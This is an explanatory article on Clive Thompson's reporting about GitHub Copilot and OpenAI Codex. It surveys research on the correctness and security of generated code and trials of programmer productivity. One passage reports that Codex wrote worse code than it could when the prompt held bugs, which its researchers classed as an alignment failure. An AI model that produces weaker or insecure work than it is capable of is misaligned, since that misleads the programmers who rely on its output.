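# Clive Thompson's early reporting on AI code generation with OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot

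## Thompson's 2022 article and the tools it reported on

Clive Thompson is a Canadian freelance journalist who writes about science and technology. His feature in the April 2022 issue of WIRED magazine covered GitHub Copilot, an editor extension that suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, developed Copilot with the AI company OpenAI, whose Codex model produced the suggestions. Codex was a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore generate text or code.

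Copilot was still a trial product when the article appeared. GitHub (2021) announced it in June 2021 as a technical preview with limited places. The general release followed in June 2022, according to GitHub (2023) in *How GitHub Copilot is getting better at understanding your code*. ChatGPT came out after that. In *Bringing developer choice to Copilot with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described Copilot as the first widely used tool to run on a large language model, so Thompson had few similar products to compare it with.

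### The author and the article

On the *About me* page of his website, Thompson traces his interest in computers to the early 1980s, when machines like the Commodore 64 reached Toronto. His parents would not buy one, so he read library books on BASIC, a programming language for beginners, and tried out what he learned on computers at school or at friends' houses, writing small games, databases and "primitive chatbots". In high school he decided to become a journalist instead. He studied English and political science at the University of Toronto, graduated in 1992, and after several odd jobs began writing magazine pieces about how the internet was changing politics, shopping and art. By the late 1990s he was in New York, writing for WIRED and the New York Times Magazine, among others.

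The Orthogonal Bet's podcast interview *Clive Thompson on the Ramifications of “Vibe Coding”* (2025) covers his break from coding and his return to it. “Vibe coding” means making software by prompting an AI without paying attention to the code.

His book *Coders: The Making of a New Tribe and the Remaking of the World* (2019) is about the psychology and worldview of programmers. In BreakerMag's interview about the book, *Author Clive Thompson on the Delightful Weirdness of Programmers*, he said that software development remained "very mysterious to people" and that he wanted to give the average person a glimpse of those who do it. So when he came to write about Copilot, he could read code and had published a book about programmers, but he did not write software for a living. According to KUOW's radio interview *Software development in the age of AI*, he returned to the subject in 2026, after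 speaking with more than 70 developers for the New York Times Magazine.

WIRED's headline for the 2022 feature was "It's like GPT-3 but for code—fun, fast, and full of flaws". GPT-3 was a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Editors commonly write headlines, so the verdict may be the magazine's rather than Thompson's.

This account of the article relies on secondhand reports, and the most direct one is very short. *It's like GPT-3 but for code*, a two-sentence notice from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, describes Copilot as essentially autocomplete for software development, then mentions a security study by the school's own Hammond Pearce, whose team found vulnerable code 40 percent of the time. The notice names neither Thompson nor a date. A university has an obvious reason to pick out its own researcher, so the notice is poor evidence of how much space Thompson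 gave to security compared with speed or enjoyment.

The missing byline matters a little because WIRED has published other writers on AI coding. *Much Ado About Vibe Coding*, a post on the Kottke blog, discusses a later WIRED article in which Lauren Goode spent a couple of days learning to vibe-code at the software company Notion. Goode was enthusiastic about the experience, but her reaction isn't evidence of Thompson's opinions.

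### From GPT-3 to Codex

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a docstring, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to write programs. A docstring is the short description in ordinary language that Python programmers place at the top of a function. This finding led the OpenAI team to ask what a model trained on far more code could do.

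OpenAI built Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on code, which means continuing their training on it. In May 2020 the team collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 gigabytes. To the team's surprise, starting from a model that had already learned English did not measurably improve the final result, although it made training converge faster.

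None of those filters tested whether the code worked, so a file with a bug could pass as easily as one without.

In the paper, Chen and colleagues describe research models and note that a distinct production version powered Copilot. OpenAI (2021) stated that this version of Codex was trained on natural language and billions of lines of public source code, and that it worked in more than a dozen programming languages but was strongest in Python. GitHub's engineers recalled in *Inside GitHub* (GitHub, 2023) that OpenAI first delivered a Python-only model, then a JavaScript model and a multilingual one, which avoided some of the JavaScript model's problems.

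The size of the production model is less certain. The largest Codex model in the research paper had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while GitHub's article gives a figure of more than 170 billion. The larger figure is close to GPT-3's size and may have been carried over from it, since a smaller model is better suited to a tool that must respond during a pause in typing.

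OpenAI retired these models in March 2023. Two years later it reused the name Codex for a coding agent, a system that carries out software tasks over many steps. Thompson's article covers only the earlier Codex, which completed text.

### How a suggestion reached the screen

GitHub's engineers describe the language model as a document completer, which receives the beginning of a document and continues it. The Copilot extension supplied that beginning by collecting code and comments from the editor while the programmer worked and assembling them into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Codex then predicted a continuation one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, and the editor displayed the result in gray at the cursor.

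In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) illustrate the process with a scenario drawn from their observations of 20 programmers. A programmer they call Axel has to read a file of rules written as "AB => C". He writes a comment describing that format and begins a function to parse the file. When he pauses for a second partway through a line, Copilot suggests the instruction that splits each rule at the arrow. The suggestion could include the arrow because Axel's comment contained it. Axel accepts by pressing Tab. If he had disliked the suggestion, he could have kept typing and it would have disappeared. A separate keyboard command opened a pane with up to ten alternatives.

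Small changes to the prompt visibly changed the suggestions. Early versions of Copilot sometimes suggested Python at the top of a new file in a C# project, because the empty file gave no clue to the language and the model defaulted to the most popular ones. GitHub's team first added a line to the prompt naming the language. About a month later, they found that the file's path worked better. A name such as "connectiondatabase.py" indicates the language through its ending and also suggests that the file will need code for connecting to a database.

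The first version of Copilot used only the file the programmer was working on, and for a time only the part before the cursor. Barke and colleagues describe the context the same way in June 2022, so Thompson probably saw this version. Functions defined in another file, or further down the same one, did not affect its suggestions. GitHub later added matching passages from other open files, which raised acceptance of suggestions by 5 percent in relative terms, and then the code after the cursor, which raised it by 10 percent. Even in mid-2023, the models fast enough for Copilot could process only about 6,000 characters at a time, a small part of most software projects.

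### Why likely code is not always correct code

A language model of this kind assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the product of those steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network so that it assigns a high probability to code that people wrote. The training formula doesn't measure whether a program runs or does what its comment describes. Probable code tends to work only because people usually write code that more or less works.

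Chen and colleagues tested that connection by giving 164 hand-written Python problems to a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. The model solved 37.7 percent of them with one attempt per problem. When it made 100 attempts per problem, the researchers got 44.5 percent by keeping the attempt with the highest average probability per token, and 77.5 percent by keeping any attempt that passed the problem's tests. Choosing by probability was therefore better than choosing at random, but it missed a correct answer among the attempts for about a third of the problems. An autocomplete tool usually has no tests to run while the programmer types, so it has to choose by probability.

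The errors could be hard to see at a glance. In one example from the paper, the docstring describes a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex wrote tidy code that added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but it left w unchanged and returned the product of only two of the numbers.

When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even when instructed to write correct code, and the gap was wider in larger models. This happened because Codex was trained to predict likely continuations, and a buggy file is likely to continue with more buggy code. Chen and colleagues classed this as an alignment failure, meaning that the model could do what the user intended but did not.

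Jeremy Howard gave a similar explanation in *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?* (2021), after trying the preview. Howard, whose work on fine-tuning language models preceded GPT, argued that such models reproduce how people write on average, whether or not the result is correct or good. He asked Copilot for a function to bundle a directory into an archive and "optionally compress" it. The function it wrote always compressed the archive and repeated almost the same line for each file format. Python's standard library already had a better function for the job.

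Howard's more interesting case was extracting comments from Python code with a regular expression, a compact notation for matching patterns in text. Copilot's first suggestion did not work. The larger problem was that regular expressions cannot do this task reliably, because the symbol that opens a comment can also appear inside quoted text. Copilot followed the request as written. Howard's web search took a couple of minutes longer, but he found a discussion that explained the problem and recommended a proper tool.

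### Designing around a model that was often wrong

Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive while the company developed Copilot, has explained how an unreliable model became a product that people kept using. He gave one account to the newsletter writer Ben Thompson (not Clive Thompson), which Feldstein (2022) quotes at length in *AI/ML as Copilot*. Friedman gave a fuller account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

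After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, GitHub's first prototype was a chatbot that answered programming questions. It made for excellent demonstrations, but Friedman recalled to Patel that in use about a quarter of the answers were superb and the rest were useless. Wrong answers are irritating when you have stopped work to write out a problem and wait for a reply, and by about September the team had given up on the format.

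Feldstein treats a similar figure from the other interview, 70 percent, as Copilot's error rate. But Friedman was talking about the question-and-answer trials, which took place before OpenAI released Codex, so the number does not measure the tool in Clive Thompson's article.

In GitHub's own article, the engineers seem to drop the chatbot and go straight to putting the model in the editor. Friedman remembers several more failed designs. One generated several versions of a whole function when the programmer pressed a key. The programmer had to ask, wait, and then read three blocks of code, and often none was any good. Short completions in a drop-down menu worked better but didn't offer the longer suggestions.

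The version that succeeded made suggestions without being asked. It offered a full block of code when the cursor was at the start of a block, and otherwise the rest of the line. It showed suggestions as gray text, an idea from Gmail, and used a model small enough to respond quickly. Friedman reasoned that programmers would learn when to look at the suggestions, such as when writing routine code or using an unfamiliar library, and would ignore them the rest of the time. Of the hundreds of GitHub engineers who tried it internally, more than 60 percent were still using it 30 days after installation.

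That is a high figure for an early product that constantly puts text in front of its user. It shows that GitHub's engineers liked Copilot, but it is little evidence of the quality of the code they accepted. Friedman compared the appeal to a slot machine, where each try takes little effort and an occasional jackpot, such as a complete function that saves 25 minutes of searching and testing, arrives at random.

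His design depends on programmers being able to ignore bad suggestions easily, and Howard doubted that they could. People tend to favor the output of automated systems and to fix on the first piece of information they receive. Copilot's suggestions triggered both tendencies, often before the programmer had thought about the direction of the code. Howard did not expect warnings to help much, because knowing about a bias rarely removes it. Chen and colleagues also worried that novices might accept code that looked right but did something else. They expected this over-reliance to become harder to prevent as the models improved.

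## Tests of whether the generated code was correct and secure

The flaws mentioned in WIRED's headline could be of two kinds. Some generated programs do not do what the programmer asked. Others do, but contain a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. Researchers had measured both kinds in Codex or Copilot before Thompson's article appeared.

### Correctness: HumanEval and pass@k

Chen and colleagues named their 164 Python problems HumanEval. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on much of GitHub, which contained solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a docstring, and the model has to write the rest. The researchers checked each program with unit tests, which call the function with particular inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Each problem had an average of 7.7 tests, and a program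 counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent, and GPT-3 solved none. The 37.7 percent given earlier is for the version with extra training. Codex succeeded in 90 percent of its attempts to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, but in only 0.5 percent of its attempts to write one that decodes scrambled text. When the researchers made instructions longer by chaining together simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and removing every third character, each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of two or three.

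Codex can write a different program on each attempt, so Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes a problem's tests. They generated n programs per problem (200 in the paper), counted the number c that passed, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that all k chosen programs fail. The reported score is the average over all problems.

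If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30 percent. Of the 252 ways to choose five programs, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 83 percent because it allows the same failed program to be chosen more than once. Chen and colleagues rejected that formula as biased.

For someone using Copilot, pass@1 is the more relevant figure, because the tool usually had no tests for picking out the program that works.

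Even a perfect score would not show that the code is secure. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that such scores depend heavily on the quality of the tests. Ordinary tests cover the inputs that a programmer expects, but attackers look for ones that the tests miss. For example, a function might add a student to a database by pasting the student's name into a command in SQL, the language that many databases use. The function works for ordinary names. But in an attack called SQL injection, someone enters a piece of SQL instead of a name, which can change the command and may let them read or delete other records.

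Chen and colleagues ran one small security test. They gave Codex models five prompts for setting up encryption and collected about 30,000 samples. The models often chose settings that cryptographers agree are unsafe, such as keys that are too short. Larger models were not clearly better. The researchers called for a larger study of the most common vulnerabilities.

### The NYU study and its 40 percent

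In August 2021, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested the security of code generated by the Copilot preview for their paper *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). The NYU notice linked this research to Thompson's article.

The team started with a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, published by the research organization MITRE. They left out seven, mostly because those weaknesses could not be seen in the code of a single file. For each of the other 18, they prepared three unfinished programs, which they called scenarios, in which a straightforward completion could introduce the weakness. In one scenario, the program had to convert three random numbers to text. Copilot's top suggestion reserved 32 characters of memory for each number, but a number could need 48, so the program could overwrite whatever came next in memory.

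The researchers requested up to 25 suggestions per scenario and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked most of the rest with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that scans code for known dangerous patterns, and judged the others by hand. They looked only for the weakness that each scenario targeted, and they counted a suggestion as safe if it stopped before the dangerous step. Both choices would tend to lower the count of vulnerable suggestions. They did not check whether the code did what it was supposed to do.

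Of the 1,084 programs from these 54 scenarios, 44 percent were vulnerable, with rates of 50 percent in C and 38 percent in Python. Two further experiments used 17 versions of one database task and 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. Across all 89 scenarios, about 40 percent of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 39 percent of scenarios, so accepting the first option was hardly safer.

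The NYU notice omits the most important condition behind its 40 percent figure, which is that the researchers deliberately chose tasks where a vulnerability was likely. Much everyday code, such as a function that sorts a list, gives an attacker far less to exploit. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which other researchers ran Copilot on the HumanEval problems and found certain weaknesses in about 2 percent of cases. They used a different detection tool, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap shows how much the results depend on the choice of tasks.

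The average also depended on the mix of weaknesses tested. Copilot's code was vulnerable in 19 percent of cases when the risk was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, and in 60 percent when the risk was a user reaching files outside a permitted folder. Pearce and colleagues describe the scenarios as artificial and note that real projects contain much more surrounding code.

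The surrounding code strongly affected how secure the suggestions were. In the basic version of the database task, 6 of 25 suggestions were open to SQL injection. That fell to 0 of 18 when the researchers added a safe database function to the file, and rose to 17 of 18 when they added an unsafe one. This fits Codex's tendency to continue a buggy file with more bugs, and it means a team with careful code would probably have seen fewer bad suggestions than a team with careless code.

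For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu and colleagues collected Copilot-generated snippets that programmers had kept in their GitHub projects. They found security issues in 24.5 percent of the JavaScript snippets, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of Copilot research. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the NYU study with newer versions of Copilot, and the share of vulnerable code fell from 36.5 to 27.3 percent, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

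None of these figures shows whether Copilot made software less secure. Programmers also write vulnerable code without it, so a study would need a comparison group to measure the difference.

### Two experiments with programmers

Two experiments in 2022 supplied one, and they appear to contradict each other.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the work of 47 people, 85 percent of them students. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them access to a Codex model in a separate window, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. Participants had up to two hours for six short tasks, one of which the researchers later dropped because its wording was too vague. The table gives the share of secure answers to the remaining five.

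| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36 percent of the assisted group (12 of 33) wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7 percent of the others (1 of 14). The comparison group was so small that one or two different answers would have changed the result considerably. Several differences were statistically significant when the researchers tested them one at a time. However, when they adjusted for experience and security training and corrected for running several tests, the effect of the assistant was not significant on any single task. For all tasks together, the p-value was 0.056,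 just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's summary that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code" is a stronger claim than these adjusted results support.

The recordings of how people worked are more convincing than the totals. In the file task, one participant asked the assistant for a function to refuse files outside a folder named "/safedir". The assistant wrote code that only checked whether the path began with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a path can begin with "/safedir" and still lead outside it. In the signing task, another participant fixed a missing import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted code that used an insecure library.

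On every task, assisted participants also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than unassisted participants rated theirs. Within the assisted group, those who trusted the assistant most tended to have insecure answers. Howard had predicted this kind of misplaced trust a year earlier.

Sandoval and colleagues, who included several of the NYU researchers, found much less reason for concern. They asked 58 people, nearly all students, to write a shopping-list program in C, and gave half of them an assistant that worked like Copilot. Participants had two weeks to complete 11 functions. Three of the researchers then spent 22 hours reading the code together to find security bugs.

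The team decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 10 percent in bugs per line, a margin borrowed from medical trials. For severe bugs in functions that compiled, they could rule out a larger increase (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result was borderline (p = 0.06). Ten percent was the limit being tested, but *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports it as the increase found. The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09 in code that compiled). For the same number of bugs, longer functions give a lower rate per line, so neither measure is enough to tell which group did better.

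In the assisted group, 36 percent of the bugs came from the assistant's suggestions, some of which the participants had edited, and 63 percent came from the participants themselves. These figures are close to the shares of the code that came from each source. One common error was using memory that the program might already have released. For 17 of the 24 assisted participants who made this error, it first appeared in a suggestion.

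The disagreement between the two papers is smaller than their headlines suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect on their one C task. Their worrying results came from Python and JavaScript tasks in which security depended largely on choosing the right library or the right way to call it. An assistant can do harm there by suggesting a choice that works but is unsafe, because a programmer without it might have searched the web and read a warning in the documentation. In the shopping-list program, the most common bug was failing to check whether a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) was empty, and participants in both groups often made that mistake.

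The studies also differed in how participants worked. Perry's participants requested code in a separate window under a time limit, while Sandoval's received short suggestions inside their own code and had two weeks. Perry's study had the worse result despite using the stronger model. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists HumanEval scores of 47.0 percent for Perry's model and 33.5 percent for Sandoval's. On balance, the studies support concern specifically about inexperienced programmers using security-sensitive tools they do not know well, but they are too small to give a general rate of harm.

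### What newer tests measure

These security results describe models from 2021 to 2023, not the coding agents of 2026. The 2025 review does not update them, because it summarizes studies of older Copilot versions.

Newer evidence on code quality comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026 by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. It tests whether the people who maintain a software project would merge (accept) an AI-written change into the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

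Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, which include readability. Graders also check the tests that the agent writes by running them on the original, unfixed code. The tests should fail there, since one that passes has not detected the problem.

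In one task that went far beyond HumanEval, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, used the new function for the first line of longer warnings but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line of these longer warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer had decided that this flaw should block the change from being accepted.

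Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and adds security patches. Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 45.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for its newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The share of solutions that clear every blocker must be at least as high as that score, because a solution can clear them all and still lose points on style. The score is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check the grading. The result is still a large advance on 2021, when Codex scored 28.8 percent on single functions, most of them far simpler than a change to a working project. It does not replace the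 NYU study, because the overall score combines security with everything else and so does not show how often a current agent introduces a vulnerability.

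## Measurements of how much faster programmers worked

WIRED's headline called Copilot "fast". Evidence on whether programmers finished their work sooner comes from usage records, controlled trials and programmers' own estimates. These often conflict, and only the trials compare similar work done with and without AI.

### What acceptance rates measure

The Copilot extension sent GitHub data on how often programmers accepted its suggestions. In February and March 2022, shortly before Thompson's article appeared, a GitHub team surveyed people in the technical preview and matched 2,047 replies to their usage records. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reports that programmers accepted 27 percent of the suggestions they saw.

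The survey asked people how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Those who accepted more suggestions tended to agree more, but the correlation was only 0.24, which means that differences in acceptance accounted for roughly 6 percent of the variation in how productive people felt. Acceptance was still the best single predictor the team found, better than whether accepted code was unchanged some minutes later.

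A year later, *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) treated the acceptance rate as a measure of productivity. It examined 934,533 Copilot users and found that they accepted about 30 percent of suggestions, which it described as "representing real productivity gains". Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive. To justify using acceptance as a measure of productivity, the paper relied mainly on the earlier survey, which measured how productive people felt.

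The acceptance rate does not show how much time a programmer saves. Suppose a programmer sees ten suggestions, spends three seconds reading each, and accepts three that each save 20 seconds of typing. The programmer gains 30 seconds overall. If one of the three contains a bug that takes five minutes to find, the programmer instead loses four and a half minutes, but the acceptance rate is still 30 percent. The rate is also no guide to quality, since participants in the security experiments accepted vulnerable code.

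The same difficulty affects a finding about experience. The fifth of users with the least previous activity on GitHub accepted 31.9 percent of suggestions, and the most active fifth accepted 26.2 percent. Dohmke and colleagues concluded that less experienced programmers benefited more. That may be true, but these programmers may also have accepted more suggestions because they were worse at spotting bad ones. Acceptance also rose over users' first months with the tool, which Dohmke and colleagues attribute to learning. Some of that rise could have come from improvements to Copilot, because GitHub's engineers were changing its prompts to raise acceptance.

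### Two early trials of Copilot

In *Expectation vs. Experience* (2022), Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman timed 24 people, 23 of them students, on short Python tasks. One task was to delete two columns from a data file, another was to collect the links on a web page, and the hardest was to draw a chart of shampoo sales. Each participant did one task with Copilot and a different one with IntelliSense, an older autocomplete tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. They had 20 minutes per task and could search the web.

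Nineteen of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, but the trial found no clear gain in speed. Those who finished took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). These averages exclude people who didn't finish, five with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, which is also not a significant difference. In three of the five Copilot failures, the participant got stuck debugging incorrect code that Copilot had written.

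Times with Copilot varied widely. On the easiest task, one person finished in 1 minute 18 seconds and another needed more than 20 minutes. A trial with only eight people per task and tool could miss a moderate gain in speed.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, reported a much larger effect. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to use JavaScript to write a simple HTTP server, which reads a request for a web page and returns the page or an error message. Timing stopped when the code passed 12 tests, which participants could see from the start. Participants earned more for finishing faster, up to $160 for finishing within half an hour.

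Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and survey. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction, a range of plausible values given the sample size, ran from 21 to 89 percent. GitHub described the result as "55.8% faster", but taking 55.8 percent less time means working about 2.3 times as fast.

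Three of the paper's four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Random assignment gives some protection against bias in the comparison, but the researchers chose the task, and it suited Copilot well. It was small, self-contained and of a common type, with tests that showed programmers at once whether a suggestion had worked. The trial did not measure code quality beyond those tests.

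Later studies found smaller speedups. *How much does AI impact development speed?*, a 2024 trial at Google, found that engineers with AI tools were about 21 percent faster. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every study that extended GitHub's experiment to a broader group has found a smaller speedup than GitHub did. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment, in three organizations, found one about half as large as GitHub's.

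### METR's 2025 trial on real projects

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested whether such gains held for experienced developers doing their normal work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

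The trial measured the change in time per task:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, after an adjustment for the tasks in the AI group being slightly harder. At that rate, a task that would take two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The developers had expected AI to cut such a task to about 1 hour 31 minutes. After the study, they believed AI had cut it to 1 hour 36 minutes.

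Peng's freelancers, by contrast, underestimated their gain. They guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35 percent, well below the measured figure. Programmers' estimates can therefore be too high or too low, so marking them all down by a fixed amount would not correct them.

Becker and colleagues looked for explanations in surveys, interviews and screen recordings. The developers already knew their code well, so the AI had less to contribute. They also reported that it did worse in large, complex projects and lacked unwritten knowledge about them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's outputs and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing or cleaning them up. The AI didn't save them time, even though this acceptance rate was well above Copilot's 30 percent. The outputs were often longer than Copilot's, however, and the rates are not directly comparable.

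The result applied to a narrow setting, and its confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues said people starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code might well see large gains. One participant admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* to withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result even three months later.

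### What METR's follow-up changed

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and many now had coding agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
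|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest a gain, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI might have saved the most time.

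An independent analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to this explanation. TFD estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. If tasks where they expected even more help never entered the experiment, the true average speedup was probably higher.

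Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer could hand one task to an agent and work on something else while waiting. It was not obvious how many hours to record for each task.

The follow-up is a good reason not to use the 19 percent slowdown to describe current tools, though it does not establish how much faster developers had become. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Newer models have also been released since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, compared people using one AI model with people using another, which avoided the problem of asking anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup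 of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one task, and it measured the gain from a newer model rather than from AI as a whole.

### Twenty times faster, or 10 percent

In March 2026, Thompson reported that some founders of small start-ups said they were working 20 times faster, while large, mature firms saw a gain of about 10 percent. Both estimates could be roughly right, because writing code is a different share of the work at the two kinds of company.

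Suppose that writing code takes up a fraction f of the total time and AI makes that part s times faster. If nothing else changes, the overall speedup is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If engineers at a firm spend a fifth of their time writing code, doubling their coding speed makes their work overall about 1.11 times as fast, or 1 / (0.8 + 0.1). That is close to the 10 percent in Thompson's reporting. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, their work would be only 1.25 times as fast. For a 20-fold speedup, everything other than writing code would have to fit into 5 percent of the original total time.

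A founder starting from nothing can come much closer to that. The founder has no old code to understand, often needs no colleague's approval, and has few customers who would be affected if something broke. At an established firm, a change has to work with code that other people wrote over many years, and they may not have written down all their reasons for it. Another engineer usually has to read the change before it goes live. An agent can produce more changes in a day, but the reviewer still needs time to understand each one.

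Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this bottleneck in records from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that all would otherwise have followed similar paths. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30 percent and changes submitted for review by 23 percent. Reviews then took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. Completed work items did not increase by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. A gain of 10 percent at a large firm fits these results, although the averages include engineers who rarely used the tools.

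There is much less evidence for a factor of 20. Epoch AI, a research organization, used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent. On a small but growing share of contributors' days, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours, or three ordinary working days. A factor of 20 would require 160 hours of work in an eight-hour day.

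Measuring output by the amount of code can also exaggerate the gain. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implied Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagreed with the analysis.

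Both of Thompson's figures are self-reported rather than measured. Founders have an interest in making their companies sound fast, and someone who builds an app in a weekend has to guess how long it would have taken by hand. They may also be counting work that they would not have done without AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of 10 times or more for value. Only two had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

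## What programmers told Thompson and how he judged the change in their craft

Having a model write the code changes more than the speed of the work. Thompson's book on programmers gave him a basis for comparison when he interviewed developers about AI in 2026.

### The craft before AI

In unSILOed Podcast's *The Coders' Mindset and Transformation of Society* (2025), Thompson said that programming without AI takes intense concentration. The parts of a program depend on one another, so one change forces a second, which may force a third. A programmer can spend three or four hours thinking about these connections before they can start. After that effort they hate interruptions and don't want to stop, and Thompson said some keep going for 10, 20 or even 48 hours.

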